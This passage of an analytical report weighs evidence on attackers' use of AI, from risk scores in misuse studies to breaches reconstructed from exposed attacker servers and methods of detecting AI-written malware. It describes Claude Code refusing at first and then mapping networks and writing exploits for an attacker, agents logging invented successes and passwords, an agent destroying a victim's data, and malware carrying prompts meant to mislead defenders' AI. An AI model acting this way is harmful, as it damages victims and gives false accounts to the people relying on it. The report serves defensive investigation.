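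The study also gives context for the September 2026 report. In most of the hacking operations described there, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic itself says those cases are not typical misuse. A reader who had seen only them would probably overestimate how often attackers let an agent act on its own inside a network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. As an invented example, suppose a criminal gets Claude to write working malware, there is no sign of a victim, and the components are rated 0.8, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying them gives zero, while adding them with equal weights gives 1.7 out of 3, or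 about 57 out of 100. The researchers chose addition because they wanted to notice such a person before there was a victim.

This makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. The choice of weights also partly determines the findings. People who used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone, but lateral movement is one of the most heavily weighted activities. The researchers tested whether their ratings of technical skill were driving the results and found that leaving those ratings out barely changed the ranking.

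The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses of AI, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people misuse Claude in each half-year, and 400 of them are medium risk or higher. In the first half, Anthropic catches 120 of those 400 and 240 of the 600 low-risk users, so a third of the people it catches are medium risk or higher. In the second half, it gets better at spotting serious cases and catches 300 of the 400, but again catches 240 low-risk users. The share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed. To explain the whole rise this way, Anthropic would have had to become two and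 a half times as likely to catch a serious case, with no improvement on minor ones. That would be a large improvement, but the timing is consistent with it. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 around the middle of the study period, then expanded its detection and improved the automated classifiers that detect hacking.

The choice of accounts could have a similar effect. An agent working inside a network produces long records of commands, while a few questions to a chatbot may leave too little to analyse. If investigators began to examine agent-run attacks more closely after GTG-1002, more of those accounts would have had enough detail to be included in the study.

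Counting the accounts that score medium or higher may also magnify a small change. A little under half of all the accounts did so, which means the boundary for medium risk must lie near the middle of the range of scores. Many accounts probably score close to it, so an increase of a few points could move a large number of them over.

The techniques changed less than the risk levels. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or deliver malware) by 8.6%. All four changes fit a move from preparation to live attacks, but they are modest, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. Some of the rise in risk is probably real, especially since Anthropic and Google both later described more attacks run by agents. To work out how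 much, an outsider would need to know how many accounts Anthropic banned in each half and how many of those it left out of the study.

### State groups on Gemini and ChatGPT

Google has more kinds of evidence than most providers because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. Google's reports combine Gemini's logs with evidence from those investigations and from its own research, so they can include attacks that used other companies' models. One example is a criminal group's zero-day exploit, which Google believes an AI other than Gemini helped to write. Readers therefore have to check which kind of evidence supports each case.

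The clearest cases from Gemini itself involve three state-linked groups. Google calls one of them APT45 and links it to North Korea. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long time. APT45 sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. The logs are good evidence of the effort, but not of how many of those exploits APT45 later used or whether any got it into a victim's network.

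APT27, a Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on an application that Google judged was "likely" meant to manage a network of relays, machines that pass traffic along to hide where it came from. Google inferred this from the design, which seems fair. The software sent traffic through three relays, where an ordinary privacy service would normally use one, and it listed mobile wifi devices and routers as supported equipment. The application could have helped APT27 conceal many attacks, even if the group used no AI in the attacks themselves.

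The third group, UNC2814, also has links to China. It pretended to be doing security research and asked Gemini to help find flaws in TP-Link router software and in programs that businesses use to exchange files. Google reported the requests but did not say that the group had found a usable flaw.

In all three cases, AI assisted the hackers more than it acted on its own, although APT45 had clearly automated its prompting. Later, in September 2026, Google reported that threat actors were moving from basic prompting to more autonomous AI in live operations (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). In November it reported that a China-linked group was building an automated attack framework, probably for spying (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). That is a weaker claim than saying the group had used one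 successfully. The attack in Otto's headline was a different operation, which Google attributed to Russian speakers without naming a group or state.

OpenAI's findings on hackers have been more modest. Its October 2025 report described Russian-language groups trying to improve malware that controls other people's computers and steals their passwords. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) noted that the groups were adding AI to their existing tools, not designing new methods based on it. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

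That report appeared after Anthropic detected GTG-1002 but before it told the public. The two companies' findings are compatible, because GTG-1002 also used familiar techniques and tools. Anthropic considered the operation new in how much of the work an agent did and how many targets it could handle at once. A provider that looks only for new kinds of attack might miss these changes.

OpenAI's October 2026 report is about Russian and Iranian propaganda, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The report therefore doesn't help establish whether state hackers now run agents on OpenAI's models. These hackers may have turned to other models, or OpenAI may have chosen not to publish what it found.

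## Reading records recovered from attackers' servers

Attackers usually work from rented servers, where they keep their tools and the data they steal. If they use an AI agent, its harness often saves a transcript of each session on the same server. An investigator who finds the server can connect evidence that AI providers and victims normally hold separately.

Suppose whoever attacked Tarn Valves left a server open to the internet. Tarn's records show that someone copied the payroll at 2:14 one morning. An AI provider's records might show that a customer told an agent to look for salary data at 2:13, but not whose salaries they were. The attacker's server could hold the request, the agent's command and the stolen payroll, which Tarn would recognise as its own. The payroll would show that the target wasn't a practice network, and the request would show that a person wanted the data. Hugging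 Face had no such request in July 2026, when it mistook an OpenAI test for a crime. The server may also hold commands that the attacker typed by hand and requests to several companies' models, and no single provider would see all of these.

Attackers keep these records for their own use, so they have little reason to exaggerate in them. The records can still be misleading, because an agent may have logged a success that never happened, the attacker may have deleted the most revealing files, or several people may have shared one account.

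Investigators get these records only when an attacker makes a mistake, such as leaving a folder open to anyone who finds its address. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that every operation it covered was discovered through an attacker's carelessness or an AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victims' own defences. The records show in detail what some attackers do, but they don't show how typical those attackers are, because careful ones are missing. For example, a spy agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and wipes its logs may never appear in this evidence.

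Carelessness isn't rare, though. In October 2026 a researcher at the security company NorForge found hackers using about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, a freely available AI agent platform, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

### The Mexican government breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to break into Mexican government systems. The Israeli security start-up Gambit Security discovered the campaign because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. Gambit announced its findings in February and published its technical report, *A Single Operator, Two AI Platforms, Nine Government Agencies*, on 10 April. The delay gave the affected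 bodies more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

The recovered material included 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude Code refused some requests at first, but went on to map the agencies' networks, write exploits and help the attacker gain wider access.

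The attacker used a 17,550-line program to feed data from 305 internal servers to GPT-4.1 for analysis. This produced 2,597 reports, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the reports identified which internal systems to attack next and which passwords to use. The attacker then used the reports to give Claude new tasks.

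Gambit could follow the data from one model to the other because the attacker had kept records of both. Each provider could have seen only part of this arrangement in its own logs. OpenAI would have seen a customer summarising a lot of data from servers, while Anthropic would have seen a customer attacking government networks with plans from elsewhere.

### Five commands for each prompt

Claude ran 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts, an average of 4.9 per prompt. It was therefore working as an agent and not just as a chatbot, usually running several commands before the attacker typed again.

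The average number of commands per prompt doesn't show how long Claude worked alone. One attacker could type 1,000 prompts and get five commands from each. Another could type 980 prompts that produce one command each and 20 that each produce a run of 201 commands. Both would average five commands per prompt, but the first would have watched the agent closely throughout, while the second would have left it alone for about four fifths of its commands. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the number of commands after each prompt and the time between prompts.

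Prompts also differ in how much they leave to the agent. An agent told to "get into the tax database" makes nearly every decision itself, while one given a list of five commands in order makes almost none, yet both could run five commands. Some commands also do far more than others. The attacker had more than 400 custom scripts, and a single command can start a script that tries thousands of passwords. The count includes failed commands, and it doesn't show whether a person approved each command before it ran.

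Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. If all 5,317 of Claude's commands were remote, the total would be about 7,090, and the attacker or ordinary software would have issued about 1,770 of them. But some of Claude's commands may have run on the attacker's own machine, which would make both numbers lower. Expert Insights describes the same finding more loosely, as activity "generated through AI-assisted workflows", which could include commands that Claude drafted and a person ran.

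The 75% figure is better founded than Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in GTG-1002, because it has a stated unit that someone with the logs could recount. It is also narrower, since it leaves out the choice of targets, the design of the program that fed GPT-4.1 and the decisions about what to steal. The attacker typed an average of 32 prompts per session and about 120 for each of the nine agencies, so a person was directing the campaign throughout.

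### Where accounts of the breach differ

News coverage of Gambit's February announcement gives different numbers from coverage of its April report. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* and ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* give the February figures.

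| Point | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations breached | Nine government agencies (Gambit's April report) | Ten agencies and a financial institution (Security Affairs); at least ten, including a financial institution (ThaiCERT) |
| Length of the campaign | Late December to mid-February (Gambit's April report) | Roughly a month (Claims Journal) |
| Attackers | One person (Hackread) | A small group (Live Science) |
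| 195 million tax records | Stolen (Live Science) | Accessed (Expert Insights) |
| Civil records, such as births and deaths | 220 million (Hackread) | 295 (Live Science, quoting Gambit) |
| Whether the agencies were breached | Yes, all nine (Gambit) | Some Mexican bodies deny it |

The disagreement over the number of agencies is probably the least important. Nine agencies and one financial institution make ten organisations, which matches ThaiCERT's count. Security Affairs may have counted the financial institution twice. The figure of 295 civil records must be a slip, since no one would list so few next to millions of property records.

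Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million taxpayer records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. It matters more whether the attacker stole the records or only had access to them. Early reports put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. If that included all of the roughly 436 million tax, civil, vehicle and property records that Gambit lists, each would average around 340 characters, enough for a name, an address and a tax number but not for a detailed tax file. Compression would leave more room, and Gambit may have found more data after February. Expert Insights reports that the attacker built a tool for looking up government records live, so the attacker may have had access to some of the 195 million records without copying them.

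The denials are hard to weigh without knowing how each body checked. Organisations often miss intrusions, and the first two companies that Anthropic told about its accidental break-ins had noticed nothing. A denial and Gambit's account could also both be true. In the security firm SOCRadar's list, the entry for Monterrey's water utility consists of several thousand procurement and bidding records. The entry for Mexico City's health department is an attack on an email server, and the one for the state of Tamaulipas is a compromise of the system that manages staff accounts. An agency in that position could truthfully say that it had lost no citizens' records, even though an intruder had got into its systems.

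Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Anthropic told the news site Engadget it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned all the accounts involved. Anthropic's statement is valuable because the company could compare Gambit's material with its own logs and had no commercial reason to agree that a criminal had used Claude against a government. The statement confirms the AI use, but not the number of agencies or what the attacker took from them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic had looked into "Gambit's claims", which suggests that Gambit found the case before Anthropic did.

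Most of what the public knows still comes from Gambit, which stood to benefit from publicity. It had announced $61 million in funding about a week before it published. Another firm may have examined one part of the case. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* mentions that Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, helped with the water utility. The attackers' motive is unconfirmed. Check Point Research calls the breach financially motivated, while Simpson said only that the attackers "may have been" after government identities that they could use to create false ones.

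### Bissa Scanner

An attack with far more victims than the Mexican breach may involve AI much less. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) analysed a server that a criminal had left open with more than 13,000 files on it. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* names the analysts as Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The criminal ran a program called Bissa Scanner, which checked millions of websites for a known flaw, broke into the vulnerable ones and copied the files where websites keep passwords and keys. One of the files on the server listed more than 900 confirmed compromises.

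The server also held the criminal's sessions with Claude Code. In them, Claude read the scanner's code, worked out why it was missing some targets, reviewed test results and wrote documentation. A second AI agent, OpenClaw, was part of the same working environment. The criminal also used AI to help sort the results and pick out the most valuable victims. The scanner itself carried out the break-ins, and Check Point Research described the AI as one step back from the exploitation. The scanner tried the same flaw on each site, collected the same kinds of file and sent its owner an alert, following a fixed routine that criminals used before language models existed.

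In its conclusions, Check Point Research cites Bissa as an example of AI as "an attack component, not just as a development aid", although most of what Claude did there was development and maintenance. The DFIR Report's subtitle accurately refers to AI-assisted mass exploitation, but a hurried reader could easily conclude from it that an AI had hacked 900 companies.

A server full of stolen data can also give a wrong impression of how the thief got it. The DFIR Report describes three victims in detail. For a tax advisory firm, it found direct evidence that the scanner had exploited a flaw. For the other two, a digital payments company and a payroll company, it found the stolen data but could not tell how the criminal had got in. The criminal might have used a password from an earlier theft or bought the data from someone else.

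Stolen files are just as hard to count. The criminal's online storage held more than 65,000 entries but only about 30,000 distinct file names, because the scanner had uploaded many files more than once. Counting entries would have more than doubled the total.

Keys to AI services were the largest category of stolen passwords and keys. Hackers could use them to hide behind legitimate customers.

### A ransomware gang and a coding assistant

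In August 2026 Gambit reported on Aur0ra (also spelled Aurora), a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. The gang had left exposed a server containing 28 chat sessions with the agent in Cursor, a programming assistant owned by SpaceX. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was by then much less capable than Anthropic's best model. In a story carried by Claims Journal (2026), Reuters counted at least seven companies that the gang had broken into with Cursor's help.

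The gang usually brought in the agent after gaining access to the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* explains that the gang gave it passwords or an existing connection, then had it scan for other machines, find out what an account could do and try to get into more powerful ones. Sometimes they gave it only a goal, and sometimes they named the tool to use. Most commands failed at the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, but for others the agent could only report what it had tried.

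These failures show that the number of commands an agent runs is a poor measure of what it achieves. An agent that needs twelve attempts to complete a step will have a higher count than one that succeeds on the first.

Reuters could check this case independently because part of the chat data was still online. Its reporters identified six victims, including the Belgian cleaning-products maker Christeyns and the German garage-door maker Teckentrup. None of the six answered Reuters' questions. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether the gang had stolen data from every victim.

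*Caught in 4K*, by the Singapore-based security firm CloudSEK, examined an exposed folder belonging to the same gang. The folder contained the hacker's tools, the commands typed by hand and the ransomware. CloudSEK used keys in the ransomware to view a negotiation with a victim, and traced the resulting payment with TRM Labs, which tracks cryptocurrency. This evidence makes it very hard to argue that the hackers were running a test, as they had told the agent. Their chats with the agent establish that they used AI, which a ransom payment can't show.

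The case has produced several totals, and they measure different things:

- Seven is the number of companies that Reuters counted as breached with Cursor's help.
- Ten is the number of organisations against which the gang used Cursor, whether or not it got anywhere. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) gives both figures.
- Eight organisations were targets in separate activity that Gambit attributed, with medium confidence, to an Aurora operator.
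- More than twenty is CloudSEK's count of the organisations that the hacker attacked between April and July, with or without AI.

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that another Gambit investigation found a suspected ransomware operator had used Claude Code at six organisations in late June. This is separate from the case involving the six victims that Reuters named.

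Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that Cursor probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster". He has read the chats and may be right, but the range is a guess, because there is no record of the same hackers working without Cursor.

In November, Markovic (2026) reported in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the gang had given agents stolen passwords and let them move through victims' networks towards the accounts that control everything else. This technique, called lateral movement, was rare among the banned accounts in Anthropic's study.

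### Card theft from online shops

In September Gambit described a campaign in which a person did much less of the work. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026) reconstructed the campaign from a server that a criminal used to prepare attacks and store the results. The criminal had left the server open, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). Between 10 and 15 September alone, the criminal launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Reuters later put the number of compromised companies at 25.

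The criminal used three open-source harnesses. One searched for flaws, another, called Cairn, carried out attacks from start to finish, and the third coordinated the campaign. Cairn needed only a target and an objective, and could then run for hours. The criminal typed 1,951 prompts into the coordinating harness over 260 sessions, mostly short instructions in Chinese. In some, the criminal asked whether a report of a company's weaknesses was worth pursuing. Others dealt with hiding the malicious code on a shop's website.

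Sela calls the harnesses "almost entirely unattended", which seems right for much of the attacking. The person typed more prompts in total than the attacker in Mexico did, but spread them over hundreds of shops, with only a few for each, compared with about 120 for each Mexican agency. The number of prompts per victim is therefore a better guide to autonomy here than the total, although a shop's website is also a simpler target than a tax authority.

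Gambit is unusually open about the quality of its evidence, which came in three kinds:

- **Files on the server.** These included the stolen data itself. At least 600,000 unexpired card records came from two companies.
- **Traces on victims' websites.** Gambit confirmed that the criminal had put skimmers, which copy card details as customers type them, on the sites of five companies. Some were still there, and outside scanning services had recorded others before their removal.
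- **The agents' own reports.** Where Gambit could not check a claim directly, it accepted the agent's word if the logs supported it, for example with a success message from the victim's server.

Gambit defends its use of the agents' reports on the grounds that the ones it could check were accurate. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because real thefts leave stolen data that an investigator can find and invented ones don't. The claims that are easiest to check are therefore also the most likely to be true. Claude invented passwords during GTG-1002, and other models may do the same. The server messages in the logs reduce this risk, and the 600,000 card records don't depend on the agents' reports. The total of 27 companies is less certain. Gambit calls its report interim, warns that it may contain errors, and expects the true number of victims to be higher.

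The records can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the criminal deleted those of 57 of the 105 attacks before Gambit could analyse them. Dividing 27 companies by all 105 attacks gives 26%, and dividing by the 48 surviving records gives 56%. The right figure depends on which records the criminal deleted and how many of the 27 companies Gambit identified by other means.

The server also recorded damage that the criminal may not have intended. In at least one case, an agent told to clean up after itself destroyed the victim's data. Without seeing the attacker's instructions, the company could easily have mistaken this for deliberate sabotage.

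InternetUA reported that the criminal kept setting up new servers after Gambit and others began taking down the old ones. On 30 November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) described another exposed server, from which AI agents had broken into three payment processors and stolen 737,793 cards. The agents used Cairn and the same flaw-finding harness as the attacks on the shops. Anyone can download both, so the shared tools are weak evidence that the same person was responsible.

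## Inferring AI use from code and malware

Attackers rarely leave their AI transcripts on an open server, so most investigators have only a malicious program from a victim's machine and must work out from it whether the attacker used AI. News reports use "AI malware" for two different findings. Some malware contacts a language model while it runs, which an analyst can prove by taking the program apart and finding the request. Other malware looks as if a model wrote it, but that only supports an inference about how it was made.

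### Malware that contacts a model

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a program called LAMEHUG. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the state agency that runs the team, government bodies received emails that seemed to come from a ministry official, with LAMEHUG in the attachment. The program sent Qwen, an open-weight model, short written descriptions of what it needed and ran the commands Qwen returned. These commands collected documents and details of the computer, which LAMEHUG then sent to the attackers.

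Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, described it in November 2025 as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. CERT-UA had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were APT28, a group controlled by Russia's special services, while Google named APT28 without qualification.

LAMEHUG certainly used AI, but the AI may not have helped much. The descriptions were fixed in the program, so the model received the same requests from every victim's computer, and any competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. A possible advantage is that a virus scanner would not find those commands in the file. But LAMEHUG ran whatever the model returned without checking it, so a bad answer could have spoiled the theft. The Hacker News (2025) noted that nobody knew how successful the approach had been.

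Google and ESET have described several other programs that use a model in this way.

| Malware | What it got from a model | Signs of real use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code, to escape antivirus software | None. Its author had disabled the rewriting function, and the program could not yet compromise a device |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and start another malicious program | Few. Google suspects one person or a small group testing an idea |
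| PROMPTSPY | Instructions on where to tap an Android phone's screen so that the malicious app stayed open | None in ESET's own detection data, but a likely distribution site seemed to target Argentina |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for more passwords and keys, using AI tools already on the victim's computer | Google saw it in real operations |

QUIETVAULT's AI use is harder to trace through provider telemetry because the malware uses the victim's own AI tools, so its requests would presumably appear under the victim's account. HONESTCUE's requests would also be hard to spot. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that they were not malicious in themselves, since plenty of legitimate software downloads a file and runs it.

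ESET and Google describe PROMPTSPY differently. ESET found in February 2026 that Gemini had a minor role in the program, whose main purpose was to let someone control the phone remotely. PROMPTSPY sent Gemini a description of the screen, made the tap that Gemini suggested and sent the new screen back, repeating this until Gemini confirmed that the app was locked in place. This makes it an AI agent, but one with a very limited task. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group cited the same program as a sign of a shift "toward autonomous attack orchestration". Google noticed that the program supplied Gemini's goal separately from its standing instructions, which suggested that the makers intended to give Gemini other tasks later. ESET's account is the better guide to what PROMPTSPY did, but Google's is more useful for judging how it might develop.

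A provider can also disrupt malware that relies on its model. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, although PROMPTSPY's operators could send the program a new Gemini key while it was running. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a newer program that consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action but doesn't need all four to be available.

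A prompt inside malware does not by itself show that the attacker used AI. FRUITSHELL, a freely available program that Google saw in real operations, contains prompts intended to mislead the AI systems that defenders use to examine suspicious files. Code that contains a genuine request to a model may not come from an attacker either. PromptLock, which contained such requests, was a university prototype.

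Most of these programs probably never reach a victim. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) describes 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, which the security company Palo Alto Networks collected. They ranged from programs that only borrowed an AI product's name to ones that ran an agent. Only 12 turned up on computers that the company protects. About 97% existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, which are isolated machines for testing suspicious files. Most of the samples seem to have come from prototypes, security tests and researchers.

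McBroom adds that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, though a security company can count only the malware it recognises. The collection still shows that a new sample on VirusTotal is not necessarily a new attack.

### A zero-day exploit that criminals may have built with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a threat actor had developed with AI. Prominent criminals had planned together to attack many targets at once with the exploit, a Python script that worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google alerted the tool's makers and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the script. Outsiders can't easily check the finding because Google didn't name the tool or the criminals.

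The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check a login page makes after accepting a password, such as asking for a code from a phone. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, so if Tarn Valves used this tool, the exploit would work only for someone who had already obtained an employee's login details, perhaps by buying them. Criminals have many stolen passwords, as the Bissa server showed, so a mass attack was plausible, though it would not have worked against every company that ran the tool.

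Google based its conclusion about AI on the structure and content of the exploit:

- **Teaching-style comments.** The script was full of explanatory notes of the kind found in a programming lesson, which criminals hardly need in a private tool.
- **An invented severity score.** Specialists rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS, usually when somebody reports them. Nobody had reported this flaw, and Google judged that a model had made up the score.
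- **Textbook formatting.** The script had detailed help menus and neatly organised code for displaying coloured text.

This gave Google "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to discover the flaw and to write the exploit. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, so it presumably had no prompts to read.

All of these clues concern the script, so they don't show whether AI found the flaw. A model might have read the tool's source code, noticed the flaw and written the exploit. A person might equally have noticed the flaw, then either asked a model for a script or written a rough exploit and had a model tidy it. The comments, the score and the formatting could look the same in all three cases.

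Google's published evidence that AI found the flaw is the type of flaw. The tool's programmers had written in an exception that contradicted their own rule about two-factor authentication. Automated scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss code that runs without errors but trusts something it shouldn't. Google argues that leading models are good at finding such contradictions, and a model could have read this tool's source code because it was public. But professional code reviewers also find mistakes like this, and did so before language models existed. The type of flaw is therefore a good reason to doubt that an ordinary scanner found it, but weak evidence that a model rather than a person did. The published clues justify high confidence that AI helped to write the script. It is plausible that AI also found the flaw, and Google may have better evidence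 that it has not released.

### Filler code and leftover files

Comments were more revealing in CANFAIL, one of two malware families that Google linked to suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. CANFAIL hides its harmful code among blocks that do nothing, and its comments point out which blocks are unused. A person hiding malicious code would have good reason not to label the filler, but a model asked to add filler might well explain what it had added. Google concluded that the attackers had probably asked a model for it.

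The evidence of AI use in LONGSTREAM is weaker. It contains working but irrelevant code for routine administration, and checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Either a model or a person copying and pasting could have produced this repetition. In both families, the clues are in the decoy code, so they don't show whether a person or a model wrote the harmful part.

Traces of a particular AI product are firmer evidence than style, because an analyst can recognise them without a feel for how models write. In November 2025 Google found COINBAIT, a fake cryptocurrency exchange for stealing login details. It included a software component from Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, and loaded images from Lovable's servers. The criminals may have used Lovable for only part of the site.

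The best evidence of AI authorship so far came from files that a developer left unprotected. In January 2026, Check Point Research examined VoidLink, a piece of malware for Linux computers. According to Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026), it looked at first like the work of a large, well-funded team, and the researchers caught it early in development, before anyone had used it in an attack. They then found its planning documents, which set out work for three development teams. VoidLink had grown much faster than the timetable in those documents allowed. AI had generated the plans, and the researchers concluded that one person had probably built most of the program with an AI agent. Security Affairs' *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI* quotes their estimate that a first working version took less than a week.

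A single developer wrote VoidLink, but its quality had led investigators to think it was the work of a team. They might still think so if the developer had been more careful.

AI-written code can also be mediocre. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports on a break-in on 3 June in which an intruder used a script to map the accounts and computers on a network. The security firm Huntress attributed the script to AI because it contained a made-up server name left in as a placeholder, too many fallback methods for the same job and too much coloured text. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had failed. AI seems to have supplied one script in an otherwise conventional break-in. The intruder had logged in with stolen credentials and took the data out with ordinary cloud tools.

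### How reliable the clues are

In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the company HUMAN Security. Kaye looks for uniform comments, log messages with good spelling and grammar, and emojis, but warns that not all code with these features comes from a model. Google's exploit and Huntress' tool were scripts, which people usually distribute with the comments intact. Many other programs reach analysts only after their source code has been compiled into machine instructions, which removes the comments. A lack of clues in a compiled program is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote it.

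Some clues have more than one explanation. Kaye thinks placeholder names suggest that the author took sample code from the internet, either by hand or through a model. The placeholder in the June script could have got there either way. Professional programmers also write tidy comments, and many of them now use AI. An attacker who copies from a legitimate project could therefore end up with AI-written code without using a chatbot. Attackers can also remove signs of AI, or plant them to make a simple tool seem advanced.

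Researchers have measured how well software can recognise AI-written code, though mostly on ordinary programs rather than malware. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector from two versions of a small language model, one trained on AI-written code and the other on human code. For each token in a file, the detector calculates

log (p_AI / p_human),

where p_AI and p_human are the probabilities that the two versions assign to that token. If the AI-trained version gives it a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.1, the ratio is 2, its logarithm is positive and the token counts towards AI. A file's basic score is the average over all its tokens, and the best version of the detector also takes the surrounding code into account.

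The researchers tested the detector on 11,773 files that a model had written or changed, including some by recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of human files, the detector caught about 48% of the AI-involved files on average. The best existing detector caught 36%, and six older statistical methods each caught less than 1%. Files that a model had written from scratch were much easier to detect than human files in which it had filled gaps.

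The detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files as AI-written. The files came from software projects begun before 2022, when language models wrote little of the world's code. The detector can also identify which lines of a file came from a model. On an outside collection of code that people and models had written together, it scored 62.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms, compared with a best score of 56 in the collection's own paper.

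The share of flags that are correct depends on how common AI-written code is among the files. Suppose an analyst runs this detector on 1,000 malicious scripts, 100 of them AI-written. It would catch about 48 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the 900 human scripts, so 84% of its flags would be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 scripts were AI-written, it would catch about 5 and wrongly flag about 10, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. In both cases it would miss about half of the AI-written scripts.

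AI use is likely to be harder to detect in malware than in ordinary code, because malware authors may be trying to mislead. *Droid* (2025), which presents a collection of code for training and testing detectors, found most existing detectors "almost entirely unusable" on AI code altered to look human. *AICD Bench* (2026) adds that high scores usually come from controlled tests, which give little idea of how a detector will handle new models, other programming languages or deliberate disguise. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of AI-generated code in ordinary software, tested seven detectors made for prose and found that they struggled with code.

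Detectors also go out of date. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) compared 18 human-written programs with 18 from each of seven AI code generators. Two specialised detectors were right half the time because they labelled almost everything as AI-written, and half of the 36 programs in each comparison were.

One of them, DetectCodeGPT, also appeared in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where it caught almost no AI-written files. Both results are possible if a detector's scores barely separate human from AI code, because the choice of cut-off then determines whether it flags nearly everything or almost nothing.

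Djire also asked eight general-purpose language models to judge whether AI had written the programs. GPT-5-mini did best, but its results fell sharply when Djire told it to first consider particular features of the code and the code's purpose. Claude Sonnet 5 did far better on programs from ChatGPT than on those from StarCoder. The test included only 18 human programs, so the exact scores mean little, but a chatbot's answer about whether AI wrote a suspicious script is weak evidence for an investigator.

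All these studies tested detection software. Experienced analysts may do better, because they can notice an impossible severity score or a comment that defeats its own purpose. But Google gave no error rate for its "high confidence", and one would have been hard to calculate without a set of criminal scripts whose authorship was already known.

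## Judging how much of the attack the AI carried out

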